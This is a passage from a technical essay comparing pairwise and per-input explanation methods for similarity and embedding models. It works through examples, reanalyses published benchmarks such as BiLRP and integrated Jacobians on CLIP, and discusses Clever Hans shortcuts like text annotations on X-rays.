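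Pair matrices are not immune. If we apply Hessian × Product to the cosine of a positively homogeneous encoder, every row and every column sums to zero. Comparing the image with patches (2, 0) and (0, 2) with itself gives

$$\text{cosine: }\begin{pmatrix}0.25&-0.25\\-0.25&0.25\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{lengths held fixed: }\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The per-input map of this perfect match is blank, but the pair matrix still connects each patch with its copy. Pairs do not always have this advantage. If the second image has only the single patch (1, 0), each row of the pair matrix has one entry, which must be zero, so the matrix is blank while the heatmap shows +0.35 and −0.35. The rule that rows add up to the heatmap applies to cosine scores only if we hold the lengths fixed.

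### Squared distance

The gradient of the squared distance $\|u-v\|^2$ with respect to $u$ is $2(u-v)$, which is also zero at a perfect match and otherwise points along the difference between the embeddings. In the first example, $u-v$ is (0, 1). Gradient × input gives 0 to the patch (2, 0), which resembles the second image, and 2 to the patch (0, 2), which doesn't, so the heatmap is bright where the images differ.

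In a distance heatmap, a bright region is evidence against the match. This suits a person who wants to know why a face-verification system rejected a pair, but someone who wants to know why it accepted one could easily misread the map. If the encoder scales every embedding to length one, the gradient map of squared distance is the cosine map multiplied by −2.

### Why integrated gradients can avoid the blank map

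Even if the two embeddings match perfectly at the end of the integrated gradients path, they usually point in different directions earlier on it, where the derivative is not zero.

Suppose the encoder returns its two input features unchanged, both inputs are (1, 1), and the reference is (1, 0). The cosine rises from 0.71 at the reference to 1 at the input. Gradient × input gives 0 to both features. Integrated gradients gives 0.29 to the second feature and 0 to the first, which has the same value in the input and the reference. The integrated gradients map therefore accounts for the rise of 0.29 but not for the cosine of 0.71 at the reference.

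This remedy fails when the encoder is positively homogeneous and the reference is a black image. The path then changes only the image's brightness, so the direction of the embedding stays the same. For a perfect match, the derivative of the cosine similarity is therefore zero along the whole path, and the heatmap is blank.

For an imperfect match, the derivative grows without limit as the image gets darker, so the average doesn't converge as steps are added. With 50 evenly spaced steps ending at the full image, the map is about 4.5 times gradient × input. With 2,500 steps it is about 8.4 times, and it still sums to zero. A network with biases can avoid this, because it gives a black image a nonzero embedding, and darkening an image can change the direction of its embedding.

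A cosine model therefore needs a reference with a nonzero embedding. For a dot product, such a reference brings back the single-feature terms that vanish in the derivation by Eberle and colleagues.

### Four parts of a score

Any similarity score splits into four parts once we have chosen a reference input for each side:

$$\begin{aligned}y(x,x') ={}& y(r,r')\\ &+ \big[y(x,r')-y(r,r')\big]\\ &+ \big[y(r,x')-y(r,r')\big]\\ &+ \big[y(x,x')-y(r,x')-y(x,r')+y(r,r')\big]\end{aligned}$$

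The first line is a constant, the score of the two references. The second is the *main effect* of $x$, what $x$ adds to the score when its partner is neutral. The third is the main effect of $x'$. The last is the interaction, which depends on both inputs. Everything except $y(x,x')$ cancels when we add the lines, so the split is always exact.

Möller and colleagues, working on text, and Moeller and colleagues, working on CLIP, split only the interaction across pairs of features, so their matrices leave out the other three parts.

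For a dot product, let both references have the embedding $m$, and write the two inputs' embeddings as $m+d$ and $m+d'$. The four parts are then $m\cdot m$, $m\cdot d$, $m\cdot d'$ and $d\cdot d'$. If $m$ is long compared with $d$ and $d'$, most of the score comes from the first three.

The following numbers are invented. The reference has the embedding (3, 0), and a query with the embedding (4, 1) retrieves two results.

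| | Result A, (4, 2) | Result B, (5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 9 | 9 |
| Main effect of the query | 3 | 3 |
| Main effect of the result | 3 | 6 |
| Interaction | 3 | 2 |
| Score | 18 | 20 |

Result B ranks first, even though its pair matrix sums to 2 and result A's sums to 3. Someone who saw only the pair matrices would expect the opposite order. B ranks higher because of its main effect, which would be the same for any query.

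A per-input map suits a result's main effect because that effect depends on only one input. Integrated gradients can divide it completely among that input's features, and the query has no matching region for the map to omit. The usual heatmap of the result, with the query held fixed, covers both the main effect and the interaction. Its values sum to 6 for A and 8 for B, which agrees with the ranking.

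If we instead choose a reference with a zero embedding, the constant and the main effects disappear and the interactions become 18 and 20, even though the model and the inputs haven't changed. How much of a dot product counts as interaction therefore depends on the reference. A zero reference makes the pair matrix complete, but the matrix doesn't separate the 9 points that come from the common component $m$ from the points for specific matches.

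With squared distance, however, no shared reference removes the main effects. In the same notation, squared distance equals $\|d\|^2+\|d'\|^2-2\,d\cdot d'$. The first two terms each depend on one input, and each is zero only if its input has the same embedding as the reference. The claim that only interactions contribute is therefore false for a model that scores by distance.

### How much embeddings have in common

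Real embeddings often share a large component. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025), in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*, averaged the embeddings of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for a range of models. In many models the average is far from zero, whereas it would be close to zero if the embeddings pointed evenly in all directions. The average also hardly changes with the language or the prompt.

All the embeddings have length one, so the squared length of the average embedding is the expected cosine similarity of two sentences picked at random. The third column below shows this value, calculated from the lengths Ren and colleagues report. The last column shows how many percentage points the average benchmark score changed after they removed the direction of the average embedding from every embedding and rescaled the results to length one.

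| Model | Length of the average | Expected cosine of two random sentences | Change after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-instruct | 0.85 | 0.72 | +0.62 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | 0.58 | +0.69 |
| bge-base-v1.5 | 0.59 | 0.35 | +0.23 |
| nomic-v1 | 0.59 | 0.35 | +0.08 |
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | 0.04 | −0.05 |

A score of 0.75 is therefore barely above what two random sentences get from e5-large-instruct, but far above what they get from MiniLM-L6. The variation between models matters more here than any typical value. Ren and colleagues tested 38 models, but they deliberately added ones with a long average embedding, so their sample can't show how common such models are.

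The last column supports the case for pairs. If we take the average embedding as the reference, removing its direction eliminates the constant and nearly all of the main effects. The benchmark scores changed by less than one point, mostly upwards. So the common component can make up most of a similarity score and still do little to distinguish inputs, at least on average across several hundred tasks. A pair matrix that omits it may lose little of what separates a good match from a poor one, but it can't account for the similarity score the model returned.

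The crowding of embeddings in one direction is called *anisotropy*, and researchers knew about it before the current encoders. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (2026), a paper on measuring bias in embeddings, cites Ethayarajh's 2019 finding that average cosines in the upper layers of BERT, ELMo and GPT-2 approach 1. Training strongly affects the crowding. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) describes earlier work in which contrastive training spread the embeddings out. It also describes work that traced the crowding to a few coordinates with oversized values.

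Measurements on invoices fit that account. In *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (2026), the average cosine between two embeddings was 0.28 to 0.50 for SBERT, a model trained to compare sentences, and 0.93 to 0.97 for DeBERTa, a general language model, with its token vectors averaged. In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, the median cosine between two arbitrary papers was 0.833. It fell to −0.010 after the researchers subtracted the mean, removed the strongest remaining direction and rescaled each coordinate. Part of these cosines reflects real similarity, since invoices resemble one another and so do papers from one field.

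CLIP has a common component too. Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, examined one version of the model on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs. They compared the length of the average embedding with the typical distance of embeddings from that average. The ratio was 0.94 for images and 1.03 for captions, which implies an average cosine of roughly 0.5 between two random images or two random captions. These ratios don't determine the constant for an image and a caption, which is the dot product of the average image embedding and the average caption embedding.

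Levi and Gilboa also measured something very close to a main effect, the *conformity* of an input, which they define as its average cosine similarity to all the others. Conformity has a correlation of 0.9998 with the input's cosine similarity to the average embedding. Common subjects lie nearer to the average than unusual ones, so an ordinary street scene has a higher baseline similarity to other photographs than a strange picture does, regardless of whether particular details match. A per-input map could show which parts of the scene make it ordinary without needing a partner image.

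In CLIP, the common component appears to be useful. Levi and Gilboa moved the image embeddings towards and away from the origin and recomputed the training loss. Centring the images on the origin lowered the loss for pairs that the model matched correctly but raised it for pairs that it got wrong. The total loss was lowest near the position that CLIP had learned. This doesn't contradict Ren and colleagues' results for text, because they measured benchmark scores rather than training loss. But it is a reason not to treat main effects as a flaw that explanations can ignore.

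### Forcing the reference to zero

The exact version of integrated Jacobians needs a reference that scores zero against every input, and such a reference is hard to find. Möller and colleagues used a sequence of padding tokens as long as the input as the reference, and subtracted its embedding from the input's embedding so that the reference embeds to zero. They also replaced cosine similarity with the dot product, because cosine similarity is undefined for a zero vector.

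This adjustment changes the model, because the shifted dot product keeps only the interaction part of the original one and drops the constant and both main effects. In the invented example, A's score would fall from 18 to 3 and B's from 20 to 2, which would reverse their ranking. Möller and colleagues therefore fine-tuned each adjusted model on human similarity ratings for five passes through the training data. They fine-tuned standard versions on the same ratings for comparison.

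The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings, multiplied by 100. The first two models had already been trained to compare sentences, and the other three only as language models.

| Model | Standard, cosine | Adjusted, cosine | Adjusted, dot product |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-MPNet | 87.6 | 85.9 | 82.6 |
| S-distillRoBERTa | 86.3 | 85.7 | 80.7 |
| MPNet | 86.3 | 85.1 | 80.4 |
| distillRoBERTa | 84.6 | 80.4 | 73.4 |
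| RoBERTa | 86.1 | 77.7 | 68.8 |

Möller and colleagues call the loss in performance modest, citing a 1.7-point drop for S-MPNet, from 87.6 to 85.9. But both figures use cosine similarity, while the pair matrix explains the dot product. For an exact explanation, the relevant score is the one in the last column, which is 5 points below the standard model for S-MPNet and 17 points below it for RoBERTa. The dot product also has no fixed maximum, so a sentence compared with itself no longer scores 1.

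The good results for S-MPNet show that a model can learn to predict these ratings fairly well from interactions alone, but the original model may not have worked that way. The exact matrix explains the adjusted model, and Möller and colleagues say their method's most important limitation is that it can't analyse unmodified models.

### Approximating the score of an unmodified model

The Stuttgart group dropped the retraining in 2024. The approximate version computes the same pair matrix for an unmodified model and assumes that the three scores involving a reference are close to zero:

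$$y(r,x')\approx 0,\qquad y(x,r')\approx 0,\qquad y(r,r')\approx 0$$

If they are, the interaction is close to the full score. Moeller and colleagues use this version for CLIP, with a black image and a fixed-length sequence of padding tokens as the references. They state that the result is an approximation. For text models, Opitz and colleagues write that the approximate matrices correlate sufficiently with the exact ones. This correlation is reassuring about the pattern of matches, but it can be high even if the approximate matrix leaves out a large constant.

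The third assumption requires $y(r,r)$ to be zero, which cannot hold for a Siamese model that scores by cosine and uses the same reference on both sides. The reference is identical to itself, so $y(r,r)$ is exactly 1. Even if the scores between each input and the reference were zero, the pair matrix would sum to the similarity plus 1. With an unnormalised dot product, $y(r,r)$ is the squared length of the reference's embedding, which is zero only if the embedding itself is zero. The problem affects comparisons of two images or two texts, which Moeller and colleagues also make with CLIP. When an image is compared with a caption, the two references differ and go through different encoders, so their score can be close to zero.

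The individual pair scores can still be useful when the total is wrong. Moeller and colleagues, for example, checked whether the highest-scoring patch lay on the named object, which depends only on the order of the scores. The error matters when someone reads the matrix as a full explanation of why the similarity is high.

The claim that only interactions contribute is true of the embeddings, because the score multiplies them. But if one coordinate of the caption embedding is close to 3 for every caption, its product with the matching image coordinate varies almost entirely with the image, so that term is in practice a main effect. The claim is exactly true of the input features if the score is a dot product and the references embed to zero. It can be approximately true for other references, depending on the encoder.

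Checking a particular case takes only one run of each encoder to embed the two references, after which the three missing scores are simple products. Printing them beside the pair matrix would show how much of the similarity the matrix covers, which is 3 points out of 18 in the invented example.

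## Which methods the published tests compared

Two per-input maps cannot show which digit of "37" matched which digit of "73", however well we compute them. Only experiments can show how much this matters in practice. The papers that introduced the pair methods report several, and their methods perform best in nearly all of them. But most of the methods they outperform also score pairs, and some of the tests sum the pair scores into a per-input map before measuring anything. So the results are good evidence about which pair method to use, but much weaker evidence that per-input maps fail.

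### Counting matches between digits

The digit counter is a simpler variant of a test by Eberle and colleagues. They wrote a program that counts the matches between two random sequences of six digits, and trained a neural network to return the same counts. They argue that if the network and the program agree on every input, the same explanation should hold for both, and the program's explanation is just the set of matching digits.

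The network receives each digit as a vector of ten non-negative numbers, so a sequence becomes 60 numbers. The researchers made the digit vectors correlated so that the task would not be too easy. The 60 numbers pass through two hidden layers of 100 neurons to an embedding with 50 coordinates. The dot product of two embeddings is the predicted count. After training, the mean squared error was 0.001, so a typical prediction was off by about 0.03 of a match.

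Every explanation method in the test scores all 60 × 60 pairs of input numbers. Eberle and colleagues add up the scores for each pair of digits to get a 6 × 6 table. They compare this table with the true one by cosine similarity, treating each as a list of 36 numbers, and average the result over many examples. A method gets 1 if its table is proportional to the true one.

| Method | Score for a pair of features | Average cosine similarity to the truth |
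|---|---|---|
| "Saliency" | $(x_i\,x'_{i'})^2$ | 0.31 |
| "Curvature" | $\left(\dfrac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i\,\partial x'_{i'}}\right)^2$ | 0.30 |
| Hessian × Product | $x_i\,x'_{i'}\,\dfrac{\partial^2 y}{\partial x_i\,\partial x'_{i'}}$ | 0.77 |
| BiLRP | sum of outer products of LRP maps | 0.89 |

The name "Saliency" is misleading because, for classifiers, it usually means a heatmap made from gradients. This formula uses neither gradients nor the network's output. It squares the product of two input values, so it would return the same table for an untrained network. Eberle and colleagues acknowledge that the method "does not know the task". Like the other three methods, it scores pairs, so the test included no per-input map.

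We can work out how little "Saliency" contains. (This calculation and the ones that follow on the digit test are not from the paper.) Adding up its scores for digit $a$ of one sequence and digit $b$ of the other gives

$$\sum_{i\in a}\sum_{i'\in b}(x_i\,x'_{i'})^2=\|x_a\|^2\,\|x'_b\|^2$$

which depends only on the lengths of the two digits' vectors. If all the vectors are about equally long, every cell of the table holds the same number. The cosine similarity of such a blank table to a true table with $N$ matches is $\sqrt{N}/6$. Two random sequences have 3.6 matches on average if position doesn't matter, since there are 36 pairs of digits and one in ten matches. Averaged over random sequences, a blank table scores about 0.31, the figure in the paper.

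A method with no information about the true matches scores 0.31 on this test, and "Curvature" does no better. Hessian × Product clearly finds the matches, but it also adds spurious negative scores. BiLRP removes most of these when its parameter $\gamma$ is 0.09. The best values of $\gamma$ in the test were small but above zero. For an ordinary model, there is no table of true matches to tune $\gamma$ against.

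### What correct per-input maps would have scored

The missing comparison is easy to work out by hand. If both per-input maps are exactly right, the natural way to estimate a pair matrix from them is to take an outer product, multiplying each row sum by each column sum, and divide by the similarity score.

If the sequences have $k$ separate one-to-one matches, each map has $k$ ones. The guess spreads the score evenly over $k^2$ cells, with $1/k$ in each, while the true table has a 1 in only $k$ of them. The cosine similarity between the two is $1/\sqrt{k}$.

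| Separate matches | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of the guess to the truth | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

To compare these numbers with 0.77 and 0.89, we need to know what counted as a match. The paper's description fits both a program that compares digits only at the same position and one that compares every digit with every other. The reported numbers rule out the same-position count. Representing that count as a dot product takes 55 coordinates, one for the average count and nine for each of the six positions. With 50 coordinates, the mean squared error can't fall below 0.05, fifty times the error the network reached. A blank table would also have scored only about 0.19 under the same-position rule.

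Matches therefore count wherever they occur, and a repeated digit produces several at once, as in "33" and "33". To cover such cases, let digit $d$ occur $a_d$ times in one sequence and $b_d$ times in the other, and write $n_d=a_d b_d$ for the number of matches it produces. The guess then has a cosine similarity to the truth of

$$\frac{\sum_d n_d^2}{\sqrt{\sum_d n_d\;\sum_d n_d\,a_d\;\sum_d n_d\,b_d}}$$

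If the 3 occurs twice on the left and once on the right, and the 7 occurs once on each side, the result is 5/√45, or 0.75, slightly more than the 0.71 for two single matches.

The guess from correct per-input maps scores about 0.74 on average over random six-digit sequences with at least one match. That is close to the 0.77 of Hessian × Product, although the maps contain no information about pairs beyond their sums. One reason is that about a fifth of these sequences share only one digit, which makes the guess perfect.

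The two methods are still not equally good, because the 0.74 assumes maps without errors. Maps computed from the trained network would have some errors and would probably score lower. Hessian × Product loses points because its derivatives are noisy, whereas the correct maps lose points only because they lack the pairs. BiLRP's 0.89 is well above both. Measured against correct per-input maps, the gain from pair scores is 0.15, much smaller than the near-tripling from 0.31 to 0.89 might suggest.

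Random sequences are also an easy test of pairing. If both sequences contained the same six different digits in different orders, correct per-input maps would be all ones whatever the order. The pair matrix guessed from those maps would score 0.41, while a correct one would score 1. Running gradient × input and LRP on such sequences with the existing network would directly test what Eberle and colleagues argue from theory.

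### Pointing at named objects

Moeller and colleagues tested integrated Jacobians on CLIP with photographs in which people had drawn boxes around objects. For each image patch, they added up the pair scores of the caption words that described one object, then checked whether the highest-scoring patch lay inside that object's box. They call the share of successes pointing accuracy. A second measure, pointing energy, is the share of positive scores that falls inside the box. They used only objects whose class appeared once in the photograph and whose box was larger than one patch, which left about 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO and 8,000 from Flickr30k, another collection of captioned photographs.

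They compared their method with three others. The Image-Text Similarity Map takes the dot product of every patch vector with every token vector, in one version from the output layer and in another from a hidden layer. InteractionLIME covers random patches and tokens and fits a table of pair scores to the resulting similarities. Interaction-CAM multiplies derivatives from the two encoders. The table shows the results for OpenAI's original model, in percent.

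| Method | Accuracy, COCO | Median energy, COCO | Accuracy, Flickr30k | Median energy, Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 79.0 | 72.3 | 72.1 | 64.4 |
| Interaction-CAM | 54.6 | 38.6 | 51.4 | 33.5 |
| Similarity map, hidden layer | 38.1 | 29.8 | 37.4 | 29.5 |
| InteractionLIME | 34.9 | 27.9 | 33.1 | 25.8 |
| Similarity map, output layer | 21.4 | 18.1 | 23.3 | 19.5 |

Integrated Jacobians also beat Interaction-CAM by 25 to 28 points of accuracy on three more versions of CLIP that Moeller and colleagues had fine-tuned on COCO. There is no accuracy figure for a randomly chosen patch, so we can't tell how far above chance the weakest methods are.

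Every method in the table scores pairs. Moeller and colleagues show that Interaction-CAM is a special case of integrated Jacobians. It uses a reference of zeros and computes the derivatives once, at the input itself, instead of averaging them over 50 steps. The 24-point gap between the top two rows on COCO therefore measures the benefit of averaging and of a better reference, not of scoring pairs. The same choice separates gradient × input from integrated gradients among per-input maps.

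Moeller and colleagues show per-input maps only in an illustration, with one map for a whole image and one for a whole caption. They took their test procedure from a 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues, which had compared a range of first-order methods on CLIP, but they did not run those methods alongside their own.

A single map for the whole caption would be a weak baseline in this test. If the caption names a dog and a cat, the map's one brightest patch has to locate both animals. Unless their boxes overlap, that patch can fall inside only one of them, so the map can score at most 50% on such a caption.

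A fairer comparison would use heatmaps recomputed for shorter captions. To find the dog, we replace the caption with "a dog", hold it fixed and draw an ordinary heatmap of the photograph. For the cat, we do the same with "a cat". This takes one heatmap for each named object and no pair scores. It might even locate the objects more accurately, because the vector for "dog" in the full caption can contain information from the words around it.

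Shortening the caption changes the comparison, just as covering everything except one region does, so the recomputed map doesn't explain the full caption's score. The pointing test can't detect this because the box around the dog is the same whatever else the caption mentions.

Researchers could also test whether the recomputed map reproduces the finding that phrases often get negative scores with the wrong object. If the cat's patches lower the similarity to "a dog", an ordinary signed heatmap for that caption can show them as negative. Until someone runs this comparison, the 79.0% shows that integrated Jacobians locate objects well, but doesn't show that pairwise scores are necessary to locate them.

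Pointing accuracy depends on the model as well as on the explanation. Integrated Jacobians scored between 52.3% and 79.0% on COCO across six CLIP models of nearly the same design but different training data. Fine-tuning one of these models on COCO raised the score from 63.3% to 83.2%. A correct explanation can also fail the test. If a model matches boats by the water around them, for example, a correct heatmap highlights the water and misses the boat. Comparing methods on the same model, as in the table, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because a method that gives more weight to distinct objects than to their surroundings scores higher whether or not the model relies more on those objects.

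### Removing patches and words

Moeller and colleagues also ran deletion and insertion tests. They removed the image's highest-scoring patches step by step, recording its similarity to the intact caption. They then did the same with the caption's words, keeping the image intact. The table gives the areas under the curves on COCO for OpenAI's model. A lower area is better for deletion, and a higher area is better for insertion.

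| Order of removal or insertion | Image deletion | Image insertion | Caption deletion | Caption insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Jacobians | 16.33 | 24.43 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| Interaction-CAM | 21.04 | 20.47 | 1.35 | 0.95 |
| Similarity map, hidden layer | 20.91 | 20.60 | 1.30 | 0.92 |
| Similarity map, output layer | 23.97 | 16.24 | 1.15 | 0.99 |
| InteractionLIME | 20.25 | 20.58 | 1.07 | 1.04 |
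| Random | 20.47 | 20.47 | 1.31 | 0.96 |

On image deletion, three of the four comparison methods did worse than removing patches at random, and InteractionLIME was barely better. The same happened on a fine-tuned model trained on LAION, a large public collection of captioned images, where random removal scored 85.04, Interaction-CAM a worse 91.39 and integrated Jacobians a better 65.94. Outperforming such weak methods is only weak evidence for integrated Jacobians, but they also clearly beat random removal.

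InteractionLIME did much better on captions, and on the LAION model it beat integrated Jacobians at both caption tests. Moeller and colleagues suspect that its trouble with images comes from the number of patches. They estimate about 10 tokens and 200 patches, which gives the method's table around 2,000 entries, but they fitted it to only 1,000 partly covered inputs. Its image scores may therefore reflect the number of samples more than the method. They also had to reimplement the method because its code was not available.

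These tests use the pair scores only after summing them over the caption, because ranking patches for removal requires one number per patch. The sums form a per-input, or first-order, map. For integrated Jacobians, this is the integrated gradients map for a single score, the similarity to the caption minus the similarity to the reference caption. Computing that map directly, without a pair matrix, would give the same removal order. The deletion results therefore support the first-order map but can't show whether the pair scores were right.

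Inputs with missing parts no longer resemble the training data, so Moeller and colleagues added a test with natural inputs. They replaced one object in a caption with a different but plausible one, then checked the similarity score and the pair scores between the object's words and its box in the image. On a small handmade set from COCO, both fell in 95.2% of cases. On a larger set that a program generated from templates, the similarity score fell in 89.1% of cases and the pair scores in 74.1%.

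This test uses the pairs, since it follows a single phrase and a single region. On the generated captions, though, the similarity fell more often than the region's scores did, by 15 percentage points. In at least 15% of cases, then, the wrong word lowered the similarity, but the explanation didn't place the drop where a person would expect it. The test included no other explanation method, so there is nothing to compare these figures with. It would have been simple to draw an ordinary heatmap of the photograph for each caption, add up its values inside the box, and count how often the sum fell.

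### Tests on sentences

Vasileiou and Eberle ran two tests of BiLRP on text. In the first, which resembles the digit test, they fine-tuned a BERT encoder to count the nouns two sentences share, so the true explanation links each shared noun in one sentence to the same noun in the other. They compared BiLRP with Hessian × Product and dot products between the token embeddings.

BiLRP had an average cosine similarity to the ground truth of 0.81, compared with 0.67 for the token embeddings and 0.62 for Hessian × Product. The token embeddings linked all identical words, not just nouns. Hessian × Product was more selective but produced many negative scores, as it did with digits, and in this test the noise put it behind the token embeddings.

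The true explanation is less certain than in the digit test. The model's counts had a mean squared error of 0.21 on the training sentences and 0.87 on the test sentences, so a typical test count was off by almost one noun. If the model sometimes counts wrongly, a faithful explanation should differ from the list of shared nouns, so 1.0 is no longer the right target.

This test also left out per-input maps. For sentences whose shared nouns each occur once, the $1/\sqrt{k}$ rule gives correct maps a score of 1 with one shared noun, 0.71 with two and 0.58 with three. Short sentences with only one noun in common would therefore hardly test pairing. How far the maps' average score would fall below BiLRP's 0.81, if at all, depends on how many nouns the sentences share.

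The second test used ordinary similarity models and real sentence pairs. Vasileiou and Eberle started from a sequence of mask tokens and put the words of a sentence back in order of importance. At each step they measured the distance between the partial sentence's embedding and the full sentence's embedding. A good order shrinks this distance quickly, so a smaller area under the distance curve is better. The table shows the areas for 1,379 sentence pairs.

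| Model | Random order | Token embeddings | Hessian × Product | BiLRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 10.28 | 10.86 | 10.97 | 7.80 |
| Multilingual BERT | 6.16 | 5.98 | 5.82 | 4.92 |
| SBERT | 17.19 | 16.94 | 17.20 | 14.52 |
| SGPT | 24.41 | 23.65 | 23.22 | 22.70 |

BiLRP did best on all four models, and again on 100 pairs of biomedical sentences. Its area was 24% below that of a random order for BERT, but only 7% below for SGPT, which is built on a GPT-style network. Hessian × Product did no better than a random order on BERT and SBERT, so here too BiLRP's margin over it is mostly a margin over a random order.

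Vasileiou and Eberle state that they ranked the words of one sentence by summing each word's pair scores over the other sentence. They therefore tested a per-input map, which should match ordinary LRP with the other sentence held fixed, apart from the effect of bias terms. The full pair calculation took about two minutes per sentence pair with 768-dimensional embeddings. One LRP pass per sentence would probably have ranked the words in much the same order.

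The table is therefore also evidence that a per-input map, computed with suitable rules, can pick out words that matter. It doesn't show how well plain gradient × input would have done. For SBERT, Vasileiou and Eberle found that the LRP shares for an embedding coordinate grew in line with its value, whereas the gradient-based shares were unrelated to it, so the sums of Hessian × Product may not resemble gradient × input on the similarity score.

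A larger problem is that the test measures the distance between a sentence's embedding and its own final position, not its similarity to the other sentence. The other sentence affects only the order in which words are restored. When the digit counter compares "37" with "35", the 3 accounts for all of the similarity and the 7 for none. But restoring either digit of "37" first leaves the embedding one digit short, at a distance of 1 from the full embedding, so a map that wrongly credits the 7 does as well as the correct one.

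### Comparisons that include both kinds

Baniecki and colleagues extended the pointing test and the insertion and deletion tests to pairs. They report that pair methods, including their own, did better than first-order methods on COCO and ImageNet. This is the most relevant published evidence for pairs because it compares them directly with first-order methods.

How much such a result means depends on what the test removes. The tests on patches and words above covered parts of only one input, so information about pairs couldn't help. It can help when a test covers parts of both inputs at once, because the result then depends on which parts stay visible together.

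Suppose we compare "37" with "73", cover all four digits, and then reveal two to get the highest possible similarity. The per-input maps give every digit a 1, so they don't help us choose. Only two of the six possible choices reveal a match, the two 3s or the two 7s, so choosing at random gives an average similarity of one third. The pair matrix shows which digits match, so we can use it to get a similarity of 1 every time.

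The advantage is real, but a test that covers both inputs favours explanations with pairs, just as Plummer and colleagues' test on one photograph favoured maps made with a fixed partner. Which design is fairer depends on what people will use the explanation for. If they want to know where in a search result the match lies, the query stays intact, so a test on one input reflects that use. If they want to know which parts of two inputs the model matched, the test has to vary both.

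## Whether the missing pairs matter for finding spurious matches

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans seemed to solve sums by tapping his hoof, but he was reacting to his questioner, who unwittingly relaxed when the taps reached the right number. A model shows a *Clever Hans effect* when it gets the right answer from something irrelevant to the task. For example, a similarity model might match two X-rays of the same disease because both carry printed text. It would do well in tests but fail on X-rays without the text. An auditor wants to find such matches early, and pair scores justify their extra computation only if they change the auditor's conclusions.

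Suppose two X-rays have a similarity of 10, and each shows a printed label and the lungs. Here are two invented pair matrices, with the label in the first row and column:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&6\end{pmatrix}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0&4\\4&2\end{pmatrix}$$

In both cases, the heatmaps give the label 4 and the lungs 6, so the auditor can see that the label counts for too much. If no pair score is negative, an object's heatmap value is at least as large as its largest pair score, so a strong spurious match has to show up in both maps. Negative scores can cancel positive ones and hide the match.

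The heatmaps don't fully show how much the label distorts the similarity score. With a linear encoder, erasing the label from one X-ray lowers the score to 6 in both cases. Erasing it from both X-rays gives a score of 6 in the first case but only 2 in the second.

### A corner flag and a red object

Eberle and colleagues used BiLRP to find several unexpected matches in VGG-16. They did not run per-input heatmaps on these images, so we can only infer from the pair scores what the heatmaps would have shown.

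Two of the matches came from a test of invariance, a model's ability to recognise something after it has moved or turned. The researchers divided the average similarity of nearby frames from the same sports video by the average similarity of all pairs of frames. This ratio rose from 2.30 at layer 5 to 4.00 at layer 31, which suggests the later layer is less affected by movement.

BiLRP showed that this was only partly true. For a diver turning in the air, the similarity came from the parts of her body, as it should. For a footballer taking a corner kick, a sizeable share came from the corner flag behind him, and for a golfer, some came from a small red object in the grass. The flag and the red object stayed still, so matching them inflated the score without testing how the model handles movement.

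Heatmaps would probably have revealed both objects. The flag had a large score in the pair matrix, so it should be bright in both frames unless negative scores cancelled it. The red object is easy to overlook in the photographs, but a bright spot on empty grass would draw attention to it.

The heatmaps can expose the spurious match on the flag, but they can't confirm that the model matched the diver correctly despite her changed orientation. Her whole body could be bright in both heatmaps whether the model matched her head with her head or with the feet that had moved into its place.

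The same model gave high similarity scores to two pairs of illustrations from old astronomy books, where the illustrations in each pair differed only by a rotation. The score came mainly from fixed elements at the centre in one pair and at the border in the other. Heatmaps should show this too, because the rotated content would be dim. Eberle and colleagues then changed the model to compare all flips and rotations of both pictures and keep the highest similarity. The new model matched the letters "tic" in one pair but still gave little weight to a planet's triangular shadow in the other. Only pair scores could show that "tic" had matched "tic", though a heatmap could show how little the shadow contributed.

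### Animals and astronomical tables

Even without pair scores, an auditor would probably notice the small white calf that unexpectedly accounted for one pair's similarity, because the calf should be bright in a heatmap. The match may not be a fault, since a calf is a reasonable thing to match in a picture of animals.

The match between the horse's muzzle and a sheep's head is a better candidate for an error that heatmaps hide. Both regions belong to the animals, so neither would look suspicious. But if each map had only one bright spot, a viewer could guess that the two had matched. It's also debatable whether the match is an error, because a muzzle resembles part of a sheep's head.

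The guess could fail on a cluttered scene in the same set of examples. Both photographs contained a cat, but BiLRP did not match the cats, and many pair scores were negative. If each cat had matched something else, both could be bright in the heatmaps, and a viewer would naturally assume that they had matched each other.

Scanned astronomical tables are the strongest case for pairs, because the task itself is to match the right parts. Eberle and colleagues wanted to find tables with the same numbers in textbooks from the 15th to the 17th century. They built a network that detects single digits, combines neighbouring digits into two-digit sequences from 00 to 99, and adds up how strongly each sequence appears on the page. This gives an embedding with 100 coordinates, much like the digit counter's embedding with ten.

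BiLRP showed that this network matched the correct digits between two tables with identical content, even when the digits were in different places. VGG-16 did not distinguish between different pairs of digits, and part of its score came from the table borders. An auditor could see the borders in a heatmap, but the digits could be bright for both models, so the heatmaps would not show that VGG-16 had failed to match 37 specifically with 37 while the other network had succeeded.

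### Printed text on chest X-rays

The corner flag's effect on later predictions is unknown. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues measured the harm such shortcuts do. Unsupervised models learn embeddings without labels for the task, and other researchers then build classifiers on them, so one flaw can spread to many classifiers.

Their main example is PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on medical images and captions. They trained a linear classifier on its embeddings to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The X-rays came from two sources. One was a large collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) that predates the disease. The other was a mixed collection hosted on GitHub, which supplied all the COVID-19 cases and some negative ones.

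The classifier reached an accuracy of 88.6%, averaged over the two classes. It got every NIH image right but wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 negative GitHub images (40%) in the test set. BiLRP attributed the similarity between pairs of COVID-19 X-rays to text-like annotations on both.

Pairs were probably not necessary for this finding, because an annotation is irrelevant to the disease no matter what it matches. A bright annotation in either heatmap is enough to raise concern.

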